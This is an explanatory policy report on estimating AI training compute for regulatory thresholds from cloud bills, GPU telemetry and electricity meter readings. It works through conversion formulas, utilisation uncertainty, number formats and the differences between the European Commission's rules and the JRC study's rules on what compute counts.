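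Customers normally have no access to these meters. AWS controls its servers and handles their network and storage traffic through separate hardware called Nitro Cards, which it describes as independent of the main board and its processors. Even a customer who took over the whole main board would still send network and storage traffic through a card that AWS controls. However, data moving directly between GPUs in the same server does not have to pass through the card.

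A customer can still change what the meters record by changing the workload. It could send data between nodes less often, for example, or run pointless calculations to keep the power draw steady. Heim and colleagues expect such changes to slow the work down. The readings are accurate in these cases, but the customer is trying to mislead whoever interprets them.

### Readings from inside the server

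NVIDIA's GPUs have sensors and counters that software can read through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, taken once a second. All NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation (2016) provide them, and collecting them did not measurably slow the work. The table combines the readings for the two directions of traffic between the GPU and its server.

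| Reading | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| GPU activity, which NVIDIA labels "GPU utilization" | Share of the sampling period in which at least one program ran on the GPU | Can reach 100% when most of the chip is idle |
| Memory activity | Share of the period in which the GPU read or wrote its main memory | Can be high when the chip does little arithmetic |
| Memory used | Amount of memory that programs occupy | Programs can reserve memory they do not need |
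| Power draw | Watts used by the whole GPU board | Moving data takes power as well as arithmetic |
| Temperature | Heat of the GPU's core | Also depends on the cooling |
| Processor clock | Speed at which the computing units cycle | A fast clock does not mean the units are busy |
| Memory clock | Speed at which the memory cycles | The same problem |
| Traffic to and from the server | Data crossing the link between the GPU and the rest of the server | Omits data sent over direct links between GPUs |

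The first reading, "utilization", causes the most confusion, because a GPU that shows 100% may be achieving 40% of its peak FLOP/s or 4%. None of the nine readings counts operations, but together they are far more informative than a bill.

GPUs have finer counters that record details such as how many instructions the chip has executed. These come closest to measuring computation directly, but reading them can be very slow. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for a monitoring system that used NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for debugging programs. A one-hour job would then take 13 to 54 hours, so the tool is too slow to monitor a long training run continuously.

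It is less clear how many providers hold the ordinary readings. The providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed said they often collect data at this level to understand workloads and improve their services. Published research from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba describes similar practices, and some of the underlying data is public. But Heim and colleagues list data at this level as only "potentially" collected already, and current AWS documentation supports their caution.

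AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* tells customers how to gather the readings on their own rented machines. The customer needs an NVIDIA driver and a small monitoring program, called an agent, with the GPU section included in its settings. The agent can then collect seven of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, all except the traffic to and from the server. In a separate service where AWS manages the machines, the customer also has to switch on detailed monitoring before readings for individual GPUs appear (AWS's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026)). AWS may keep other readings for its own maintenance, but a regulator can't assume that every provider has a full history of every GPU.

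Storage is another reason for doubt. Nine readings a second from each of 2,000 GPUs add up to about 570 billion values a year, compared with 2.2 million lines on the hourly bill. A provider that needs the readings only to find faulty chips has little reason to keep them all. It could save hourly averages instead, but these would hide the short rises and falls that may help distinguish one kind of work from another. A rule that relied on this data would have to specify how often to take each reading and how long to keep it.

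### Code and data

The customer's code would provide most of the information missing from a bill, including the number format, the model's design, and which data the program reads. Providers normally can't keep or inspect this code. Heim and colleagues give three exceptions: the customer agrees, the provider needs access to maintain the cluster, or the law requires it.

AWS has gone further and built its servers so that staff cannot make exceptions. It says that no one, including staff with the highest privileges, has a way to log in to the host computers or read the memory of a customer's machine. In a presentation, AWS (2026) extends the policy to AI accelerators and notes that it has written the policy into its service terms. A compliance scheme that required providers to read code would break these promises, which AI developers value because their models are worth stealing.

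Confidential computing is one possible way around the problem. It uses protected hardware to let a customer prove a fact about its program without revealing the rest. The H100 has some of the necessary features. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested the method for checking training in commercial use.

### Bare machines and whole sites

How much a provider can measure depends partly on what it rents out. In an ordinary cloud, the provider runs a hypervisor, software that divides a physical computer among customers and controls what each can reach. The hypervisor is one place where the provider can take readings. A customer that leases a "bare-metal" machine gets the whole computer and installs its own operating system, so the provider can't take readings from a hypervisor. It can still get information from billing records, the power supply and the network, and AWS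 can also get it from the Nitro Cards.

When a developer leases an entire data centre, the owner may have fewer usage records. If the developer brings its own software for assigning jobs to machines, the owner may have little more than a lease, an inventory of chips and an electricity bill. The owner may not keep hourly records for each node, because the rent is the same every month. Large developers, which compute thresholds are meant to cover, are the customers most likely to make such arrangements. The owner's records would still set an upper limit on the computation, but the developer under investigation would hold the more detailed records, unless the contract gave the owner a copy.

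### How accurate is the meter?

Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes the exact procedures it uses to allocate machines, measure their use and prepare invoices. They reason that every provider must have internal controls to get this right. That is plausible, since providers' income depends on the bill, but outsiders can't tell whether the error is 0.1% or 5%, or how a provider meters a node that crashes halfway through an hour.

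The FinOps Foundation offers software that checks whether a file follows the FOCUS format, but a file with the wrong number of hours can still pass. Version 1.4 of FOCUS also makes it easier to match usage records to invoices. Matching them will expose disagreements between the two documents, but because both come from the provider, it won't expose an error that they share.

Customers also check their bills, and a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to look carefully for hours charged by mistake. A regulator looking for undeclared training cares more about hours missing from the bill, which a customer has little reason to report. To check for those, an auditor would need to compare the bill with records from outside the billing system, such as the list of machines in the building or the log of which account held each one.

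### Who could alter the readings

A customer with full control of its rented machine could stop a monitoring agent running there or replace its output with invented numbers. For cloud customers, Rahman and Tajdari assume a weaker opponent, one that controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. That assumption suits readings that a provider takes from outside the customer's machine, but not readings from an agent that the customer installed and can edit. Readings from such an agent should count as the customer's own declaration unless the provider can confirm them.

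The operator of a data centre is harder to guard against because it controls all the software and can enter the building. It could change both the hours on a bill and the readings from a chip. This matters most when the operator is also the developer. In that case, Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the operator being unable to switch off or change the counters and unable to feed false readings into the monitoring system. They acknowledge that software alone cannot guarantee either condition, so the chips themselves would need protection against tampering.

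An inspector could also compare the readings with a meter that the operator does not control. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale with a desktop computer, checking the GPU's reported power draw against a plug-in electricity meter during 49 workloads. At a data centre, an operator that understated its chips' power draw would have to explain why the electricity company had supplied so much more.

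## How are GPU-hours converted into training operations?

Comparing GPU-hours with a compute threshold requires converting them into operations. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) describes two ways of estimating training compute. One uses information about the hardware, most of which a cloud provider has. The other uses the model's design and training data, which normally only the developer knows.

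### Counting from the hardware

A chip with a peak speed of H FLOP/s could perform H × L operations in L seconds, and N such chips could perform N × L × H. Real workloads achieve only a share of that, the utilisation U, so the training compute C is:

C = N × L × H × U

The bill gives the number of chips multiplied by the time in seconds (N × L), because a GPU-hour is one chip for 3,600 seconds. The chip's specifications give its peak operations per second (H), if the auditor knows which number format the customer used. The bill does not show utilization (U), the fraction of that peak the chips achieved.

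The Commission works through two examples, both at 50% utilisation. An image-generating model took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on A100s, whose peak speed the Commission rounds to 300 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying 200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10^12 × 0.5 gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. A language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23).

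The formula works only if all N chips were in use for the whole time. If the number changed, the Commission tells developers to calculate each period separately and add the results. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, describes a training stage that took about 20 hours on up to 512 A100s. Multiplying those figures gives 10,240 GPU-hours, but the stage used only about 2,000, so the full 512 chips can't have been running for most of that time. A provider's hourly billing lines prevent this mistake because each one covers a single machine for a single hour.

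Outsiders rarely have the GPU-hour figures they need to begin the conversion. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used Epoch AI's database of models, which had GPU-hours for only 131 models (15%). Other published details were enough to estimate GPU-hours for another 103.

### Counting from the model

The second method ignores the chips. For large language models of the usual design, the approximation is:

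C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, so the total is about six per parameter per token. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

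This shortcut came close to a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), used the shortcut and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation that included the extra work of processing long texts gave 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P in the formula should count only those. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Using the larger number would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

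Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because developers often treat P and D as trade secrets, while hardware figures are usually less sensitive. They also prefer it because it counts every operation on the developer's chips, whatever the training technique.

Because the two methods use different information, a regulator can use one to check the other. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had published enough information, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an earlier comparison in which the largest gap was a factor of two.

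The gap may be larger in the Commission's H100 example. A model with one billion parameters would have to process about 110 trillion tokens to use 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and no other model in the annex processed more than 36 trillion. The Commission doesn't give this model's token count, but it seems more likely that the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or that some of the 370,000 hours went on other work, than that such a small model was trained on three times as much data as any other.

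Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Suppose a developer's two estimates are 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The geometric mean is 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. (Their annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference at these ratios.) The Commission did not adopt this rule and lets developers choose any method, so a developer that considers the lower figure more accurate can report only that one.

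### The same bill on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a developer's bill shows 7 million H100 GPU-hours, all for one training run in 16-bit arithmetic. At each chip's peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, the run would use 7,000,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, according to Erben and colleagues. At 20%, the run used 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the EU threshold for systemic risk, and at 60% it used 1.5 × 10^25. The run would reach the threshold at about 40% utilisation.

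Utilisation varies mainly because chips spend time waiting, either for data to arrive from memory or for the results of other calculations. Both kinds of waiting depend on the model's design and the engineers' skill. Breakdowns seem to matter much less. A GPU failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

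*EngGPT2* was trained using about 250,000 A100-hours. Its developers multiplied the hours in each phase by the chips' measured average speed and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which implies about 20% utilisation and is well below the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. A cloud provider that had only the bill and assumed 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's examples, would have calculated 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and put the model above the threshold.

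The uncertainty matters only for bills of a certain size. The table shows how many million GPU-hours it takes to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | At 100% utilisation | At 60% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 8.9 | 14.8 | 44.5 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
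| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

A customer with fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have performed 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, however efficiently it used the chips. Between 2.8 and 4.7 million, it would need unusually high utilisation to reach that total. Between 4.7 and 14 million, the bill alone isn't enough to determine whether it did. Above 14 million, it would need unusually low utilisation to stay below 10^25.

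OpenAI's GPT-4 training run was so large that utilisation doesn't much affect whether it exceeds the threshold. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts the run at 57 million A100-hours, based on Epoch AI's data. Even at 20% utilisation, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation would have to fall below 16% to bring the run under the threshold.

Newer chips reach the threshold in fewer hours, but the estimate is proportionally just as uncertain. Three million hours on NVIDIA's B200, the generation after the H100, could amount to anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Seven million B200-hours would exceed 10^25 FLOP at any typical utilisation, but an auditor who mistook the B200s for H100s could wrongly report that it was unclear whether the threshold had been crossed.

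The same calculation applies to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 34% utilisation, 60,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and about 38,000 would reach the threshold in that time.

### Number formats

Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but chips process them faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore has the same training compute, but needs half as many GPU-hours at the same utilisation.

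In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted the thresholds into dollars. Assuming 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, he calculated that 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.5 million H100-hours and cost $6.9 million at $2 an hour. Training the same model in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 7 million hours and cost $14 million.

So a provider that doesn't know the number format faces another factor of two in uncertainty. If the developer with 7 million H100-hours used 8-bit numbers, the plausible range is 1.0 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^25. Based on the bill alone, the total could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixfold range.

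Many training runs also mix formats. When work in different formats shares the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the peak speed of the smallest format. This overestimates the total, which is the safer error when regulators are deciding which models to examine more closely, but it is less fair as evidence that a particular developer broke the law. In 2025, Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly, and 8-bit training as promising. An upper limit calculated in 16-bit arithmetic may therefore be too low for a developer that now trains in 8-bit formats.

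### How precise does the estimate have to be?

The Commission requires developers to report an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore believe that the true figure is between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty in them.

Billing records alone can't meet that standard. All the possible values can be within 30% of a single estimate only if the highest is at most about 1.9 times the lowest (1.3 divided by 0.7). When utilisation could be anything from 20% to 60%, the highest value is three times the lowest. If measurements of chip activity narrowed utilisation to between 30% and 50%, an estimate based on 40% would be off by at most 25%, provided the number format was known.

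The 30% rule applies to developers, and no law sets a margin for cloud providers. But a provider's estimate can reveal an error in a developer's report only if the error is larger than the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose the developer with 7 million H100-hours reports 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP for everything it ran on them. That implies utilisation of only 12%, which a regulator would have good reason to question. If the developer instead reports 0.9 × 10^25, the bill is equally consistent with that figure and with 1.2 × 10^25.

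The margin also allows a developer to exceed the threshold while reporting a figure below it. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have met the Commission's standard of accuracy.

### Measuring utilisation

A provider can start by subtracting idle time. If its readings show that the chips were idle for 10% of the 7 million hours, the upper limit falls from 2.5 × 10^25 to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider still needs U for the remaining hours.

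The Commission defines U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation", which could cause a mistake because NVIDIA uses almost the same name for its reading of GPU activity. If that reading was 95% during a run at 40% of peak speed, using it in the formula would give 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the 7 million hours instead of the correct 1.0 × 10^25.

Developers usually work out utilisation from how many tokens the model processes each second. Suppose 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model at one million tokens per second. That takes 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^6, or 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The chips' combined peak speed is 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so utilisation is about 42%.

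If a regulator multiplies the chips' peak output by the developer's 42% utilisation figure, which was itself calculated from 6 × P × D, the peak output cancels out and the result is 6 × P × D again. The two methods then agree only because both use the developer's figures for parameters (P) and tokens (D). The hardware method is an independent check only if someone other than the developer estimates utilisation, for example from power draw or from traffic between chips.

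Those readings have the opposite problem, because they include operations that the law doesn't count. For example, the Commission excludes calculations that chips repeat to save memory. If a developer repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token, of which only six count. Even a perfect count of the chips' operations would then be a third higher than the legal figure, which uses up most of the 30% margin and leaves little room for other errors.

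Erben and colleagues conclude that providers can give regulators only an upper limit on the size of a training run, whether they calculate it from peak speeds or from measured activity. Measured activity gives a tighter limit, but some of it may be unrelated to the model.

### What does the law count?

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore have two totals, so an auditor has to know which threshold is being checked before calculating one.

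The cumulative total includes the computing used for pre-training and fine-tuning. It also includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model produces, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100.

By contrast, Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, for much the same reason that nobody counts the work of writing a human-made dataset. They noted that the computing behind one useful sample depends on how many others the developer threw away, and that it is hard to tell which parts of a finished dataset a model generated. They also did not want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

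Erben and colleagues' objections are fair, and their rule would be easier to apply. But as they acknowledge, recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Leaving it out would also let developers move a growing part of the work into a category that no threshold covers. The Commission's rule has an odd gap too, since as worded it means a developer could lower its total by publishing the data.

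The Commission and Erben and colleagues also differ on models built from other models. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the parameters that a developer combines, for instance by averaging several trained models. Erben and colleagues treat averaging similarly, but would count any shared starting point only once. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would count only the largest component. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each this way, their rule would give 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's wording appears to give 10^26. Erben and colleagues accept that a developer could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they saw no evidence that this was happening.

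The Commission excludes some compute-intensive work from the total. Failed experiments and exploratory research don't count, even if the engineers learned something from them, and neither do evaluations of the model. The Commission also excludes training a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, and training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during fine-tuning. Serving users (inference) isn't part of training either. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing laws that set training-compute thresholds and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

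### An invented year of cloud use

Suppose a developer rents H100s from one provider for 12 million GPU-hours in a year and, for simplicity, does all the work in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The total is then about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows a breakdown of this total that could only come from the developer's own logs.

| Work | Million GPU-hours | 10^24 FLOP | Counts under the Commission's rules? | Counts under the JRC study's rules? |
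|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the released model | 4.5 | 6.41 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning it | 1.0 | 1.42 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for it | 2.0 | 2.85 | Yes | No |
| Failed experiments | 1.5 | 2.14 | No | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | 1.0 | 1.42 | No | No |
| Evaluations | 0.5 | 0.71 | No | No |
| Answering users' questions | 1.5 | 2.14 | No | No |
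| Total | 12.0 | 17.09 | 10.68 | 7.83 |

Under the Commission's rules, the released model used about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the threshold for systemic risk. Under the rules that Erben and colleagues proposed, it used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The provider's total is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases.

The provider couldn't produce this table even with perfect usage figures. A second developer with an identical bill might have spent 1 million hours generating synthetic data and 2.5 million answering users' questions. Its legal total would be 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, under the threshold. Both tasks are inference, and the chips may do much the same work in each. The legal total depends on whether the text was used for training or sent to users, which the provider can't know without access to the customer's data.

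Failed experiments are difficult for a different reason. An abandoned training run may look the same as one the developer keeps, because the developer may not decide until the run is over. The provider would have to know whether the resulting parameters went into the released model. It would face a similar problem with the distillation parent, whose training does not count toward the new model's total. The parent has its own total if the developer releases it.

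The provider also could not simply subtract everything that looks like inference, because some of it may be part of training. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11. More than 99% of the compute went to running the model and searching through possible moves, but they would count all of it as training compute, since the games were played only to train the model. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language models now also learn from their own attempts at problems. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, mainly to improve the model's reasoning.

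Some items are too small to matter. Fine-tuning Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on examples of good and bad answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the rest of its training. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track such items in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. In the invented bill, though, synthetic data alone accounts for more than a quarter of the compute the Commission counts, and the model would fall below the threshold without it.

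### Computing that someone else paid for

In the examples so far, the compute billed has been larger than the legal total, but it can also be smaller when a developer builds on a model that someone else trained. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters made a new model by continuing to train Qwen3.5-397B, whose parameters Alibaba has published. The team never had more than 368 B200 GPUs, and the final run lasted three weeks. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that run could have used at most about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

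The upper limit calculated from a cloud provider's records covers only what the customer did on that provider's machines. The legal total for the finished model may be higher, because when a model starts from existing parameters, the Commission includes the computing that produced them. Thomson Reuters started from a Qwen model with 17 billion parameters active for each token, so every trillion tokens of Qwen's original training would have taken about 10^23 FLOP. If Qwen was trained on 30 trillion tokens, that would come to about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the most that Thomson Reuters' own run could have used. None of Qwen's original training would appear in the records of Thomson Reuters' cloud provider. The Commission has separate tests for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties.

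Private synthetic data can cause the same problem if the developer generates it with a model that another company runs. The developer pays for tokens and doesn't see the GPU-hours used to produce them, so its own logs have no record of how many operations the data took. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset whose creators used 17 different models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use. The Commission would not count UltraFeedback because it is public, but it would count a private dataset made the same way.

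## What does electricity data add?

The calculations so far rely on the chip-hours on a provider's bill being accurate. Electricity readings can help check them, because accelerators draw power whenever they work and the company that sells the power usually has no stake in what the provider reports. The readings are much less useful for estimating training operations directly, because a chip's power draw depends only loosely on how much arithmetic it does.

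### Where the meters are

| Place | Who usually holds the reading | What it covers | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The provider, or a customer running its own monitoring software | One accelerator | Arithmetic from moving data |
| Server | The provider | Often eight accelerators, plus processors, memory and fans | One chip from another |
| Rack | The provider or the building's operator | Several servers | One server from another |
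| Building | The building's operator | All the computers, the cooling and the electrical losses | One customer from another |
| Grid connection | The electricity company | Everything the site takes from the grid | Computers from cooling |

NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* give four eight-GPU H100 servers as typical for a rack (a cabinet of servers), so an electricity reading for one rack may combine 32 GPUs. A reading at the grid connection leaves out any electricity the site generates itself.

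Power readings taken closer to the grid tend to be more accurate but less detailed. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA documentation that puts the error of a GPU's own power sensor at about ±5%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives common accuracy classes of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% for billing meters. But even a 0.5% error at a site drawing 100 MW is 500 kW, enough to run about 450 H100s with their servers and cooling.

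Some of these readings may not exist when a regulator asks for them. Vercellino and colleagues note that companies renting out data-centre space to several customers often know little about the power use of individual racks or servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) notes that detailed power readings usually cannot be retrieved months or years after a training run. An investigator who starts late may have only the site's electricity bills.

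### From chip-hours to gigawatt-hours

The earlier example used 7 million H100-hours, the figure Meta reports for training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 W, so at full power the chips would have used 7,000,000 × 0.7 kWh, or 4.9 GWh.

NVIDIA lists a maximum power draw of about 10.2 kW for its own eight-GPU H100 server, or 1.275 kW per GPU, including the server's other components. At that rate, 7 million GPU-hours use about 8.9 GWh.

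A building also needs electricity for cooling and loses some in its wiring and power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. With a PUE of 1.2, the building uses another 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour its computers use. The building's meter would then show about 10.7 GWh, more than twice the figure for the chips alone.

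The PUE of 1.2 is an illustration. Newkirk and colleagues use 1.1 for a large modern site, a value that Google's parent company Alphabet reported for 2023. Parshall assumes that cooling adds 60% to the computing equipment's electricity use at a small, improvised site, with a plausible range of 30% to 110%. For the same work, the building would use 9.8 GWh at a PUE of 1.1 and 14.3 GWh at 1.6.

The server rating is also too high for most real work. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-H100 server never drew more than about 8.4 kW while training an image classifier and a language model. Newkirk and colleagues combined those measurements with public benchmark data and found that even the heaviest job averaged 7.8 kW, 76% of the rating. They predict an average of 7.3 kW per server for a large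 commercial training run. At that average, Meta's run would have used about 7.7 GWh at the building's meter instead of 10.7 GWh.

Meta's published energy estimates can't verify its reported GPU-hours, because Meta calculates the estimates from those GPU-hours and the chip's 700 W rating. If the GPU-hours were wrong, the energy estimate would be wrong by the same proportion, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error.

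### From gigawatt-hours back to operations

If a regulator has only the 10.7 GWh reading, but knows that the building contains H100s training a language model in 16-bit arithmetic, it can still estimate the number of operations. It has to divide the reading by the PUE and the average power per server, multiply by eight GPUs per server to get chip-hours, and then apply the chip-hour formula with an assumed utilisation.

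| Assumption or result | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Average power per server (kW) | 7.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| GPU-hours (million) | 6.9 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The high estimate is nearly six times the low one, whereas an auditor who knew the GPU-hours and the number format faced only a threefold range. The extremes are unlikely, though. The 5.9 kW average comes from a benchmark run of about two minutes in Newkirk and colleagues' data, so the slow start-up pulled the average down. A server running at 60% utilisation for weeks would probably draw more. Knowing the building's PUE would also narrow the range. With a PUE of 1.2, it would be 9.1 to 12.1 million GPU-hours, but utilisation would still be uncertain.

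Using rated power to convert electricity into chip-hours gives too few hours, because the auditor divides by a power figure that is too high. The 10.2 kW rating would give 7 million GPU-hours here, while the more realistic 7.3 kW gives 9.8 million. When an auditor converts chip-hours into electricity, the same rating gives a cautious upper limit.

Meta's run shows that a compute estimate based on electricity data can be far off even with good assumptions. A building reading of 7.7 GWh, a PUE of 1.2 and 7.3 kW per server give the correct total of 7 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. But Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and the formula based on parameters and tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Actual utilisation was therefore probably closer to 25%, which could not have been worked out from the electricity reading.

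The amount of computing per kilowatt also depends on the type of chip. Parshall treats an eight-GPU B200 server, which NVIDIA rates at about 14.3 kW, as equivalent to roughly 18 H100s. That is about 60% more computing per kilowatt of rated power than an H100 server provides. A regulator who assumed that a building full of B200s contained H100s would underestimate its computation accordingly.

### Why power doesn't follow useful work

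Several measurements show that power use does not always rise in proportion to the arithmetic performed, so a regulator cannot read utilisation off a power meter.

Chips use electricity even when idle. Vercellino and colleagues, at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 and 696 W for one under a stress test. The server's other components also draw power at idle. The eight-GPU server that Latif and colleagues tested drew about 1.8 kW when idle, more than a fifth of its peak.

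Power can also stop rising while output continues to grow. Vercellino and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter language model on a server with four H100s and sent it requests at different rates. Average power levelled off at about 2.9 kW before the request rate reached 100 per second, but the number of tokens generated per second kept rising until the request rate approached 1,000 per second. A reading of 2.9 kW could therefore correspond to quite different amounts of work.

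Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 512 images and then with batches of 4,096, which kept the GPUs much busier. With the larger batches, the server drew an average of 5.8 kW instead of 4.6 kW, but training took about 5 hours instead of 27, so total energy use fell to a quarter. If both runs processed the same number of images, the second did about five times as much arithmetic per second while drawing 25% more power.

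Newkirk and colleagues fitted a curve to data of this kind. For language models, an eight-GPU server's average power in kilowatts is approximately:

P = 1.86 + 6.89 × log(x) / (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations each server performs in one training step, which is the work between two parameter updates. The first term is the server's idle power, and the second rises more and more slowly as x grows. The method's predictions of energy use were off by about 5% on average for jobs not used to fit the curve. Estimates based on the manufacturer's ratings were off by 27% to 37% for the jobs that were used to fit it.

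However, the formula is no use for estimating x from a power reading. Increasing x from 10^17 to 10^18 raises the predicted power by only about 1%, so a 5% error in the reading could change the estimate of x by a factor of ten thousand or more. Even an exact x would not give the number of operations per second, because x counts the operations in a step regardless of how long the step takes.

The same flattening appears across a whole data centre. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 10 MW site running training and fine-tuning jobs. The site drew 2.4 MW when jobs occupied 20% of the machines on average and 5.9 MW when they occupied 80%, so four times as many occupied machines used only about two and a half times the power. Even with every machine occupied, the site never drew much more than 7.3 MW.

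Peak demand is no better as a guide. Vercellino and colleagues cite Patel and colleagues (2023), who found that power peaks came within about 3% of the available limit in training, compared with about 21% in inference. The chips in a training run tend to work together and then wait together, which produces high peaks with dips between them. A site's highest reading in a month is therefore a poor measure of how much it computed that month.

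### Checking reported chip-hours

A regulator can get more from electricity data by starting with the provider's reported GPU-hours and checking whether the building used a plausible amount of energy. Suppose a provider reports 7 million H100-hours at a site with a PUE of 1.2. If its servers average between 5.9 and 7.8 kW, the building should have used between 6.2 and 8.2 GWh. If the electricity company delivered 12 GWh, the provider would need to explain at least 3.8 GWh. The cause could be 3.2 million GPU-hours missing from the report, a broken cooling system, or servers that do no AI work.

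This check catches large omissions but not small ones. If a provider left out 10% of its GPU-hours, its electricity use would probably still fall within the expected range. Readings for each server and a record of the site's normal electricity use would narrow that range.

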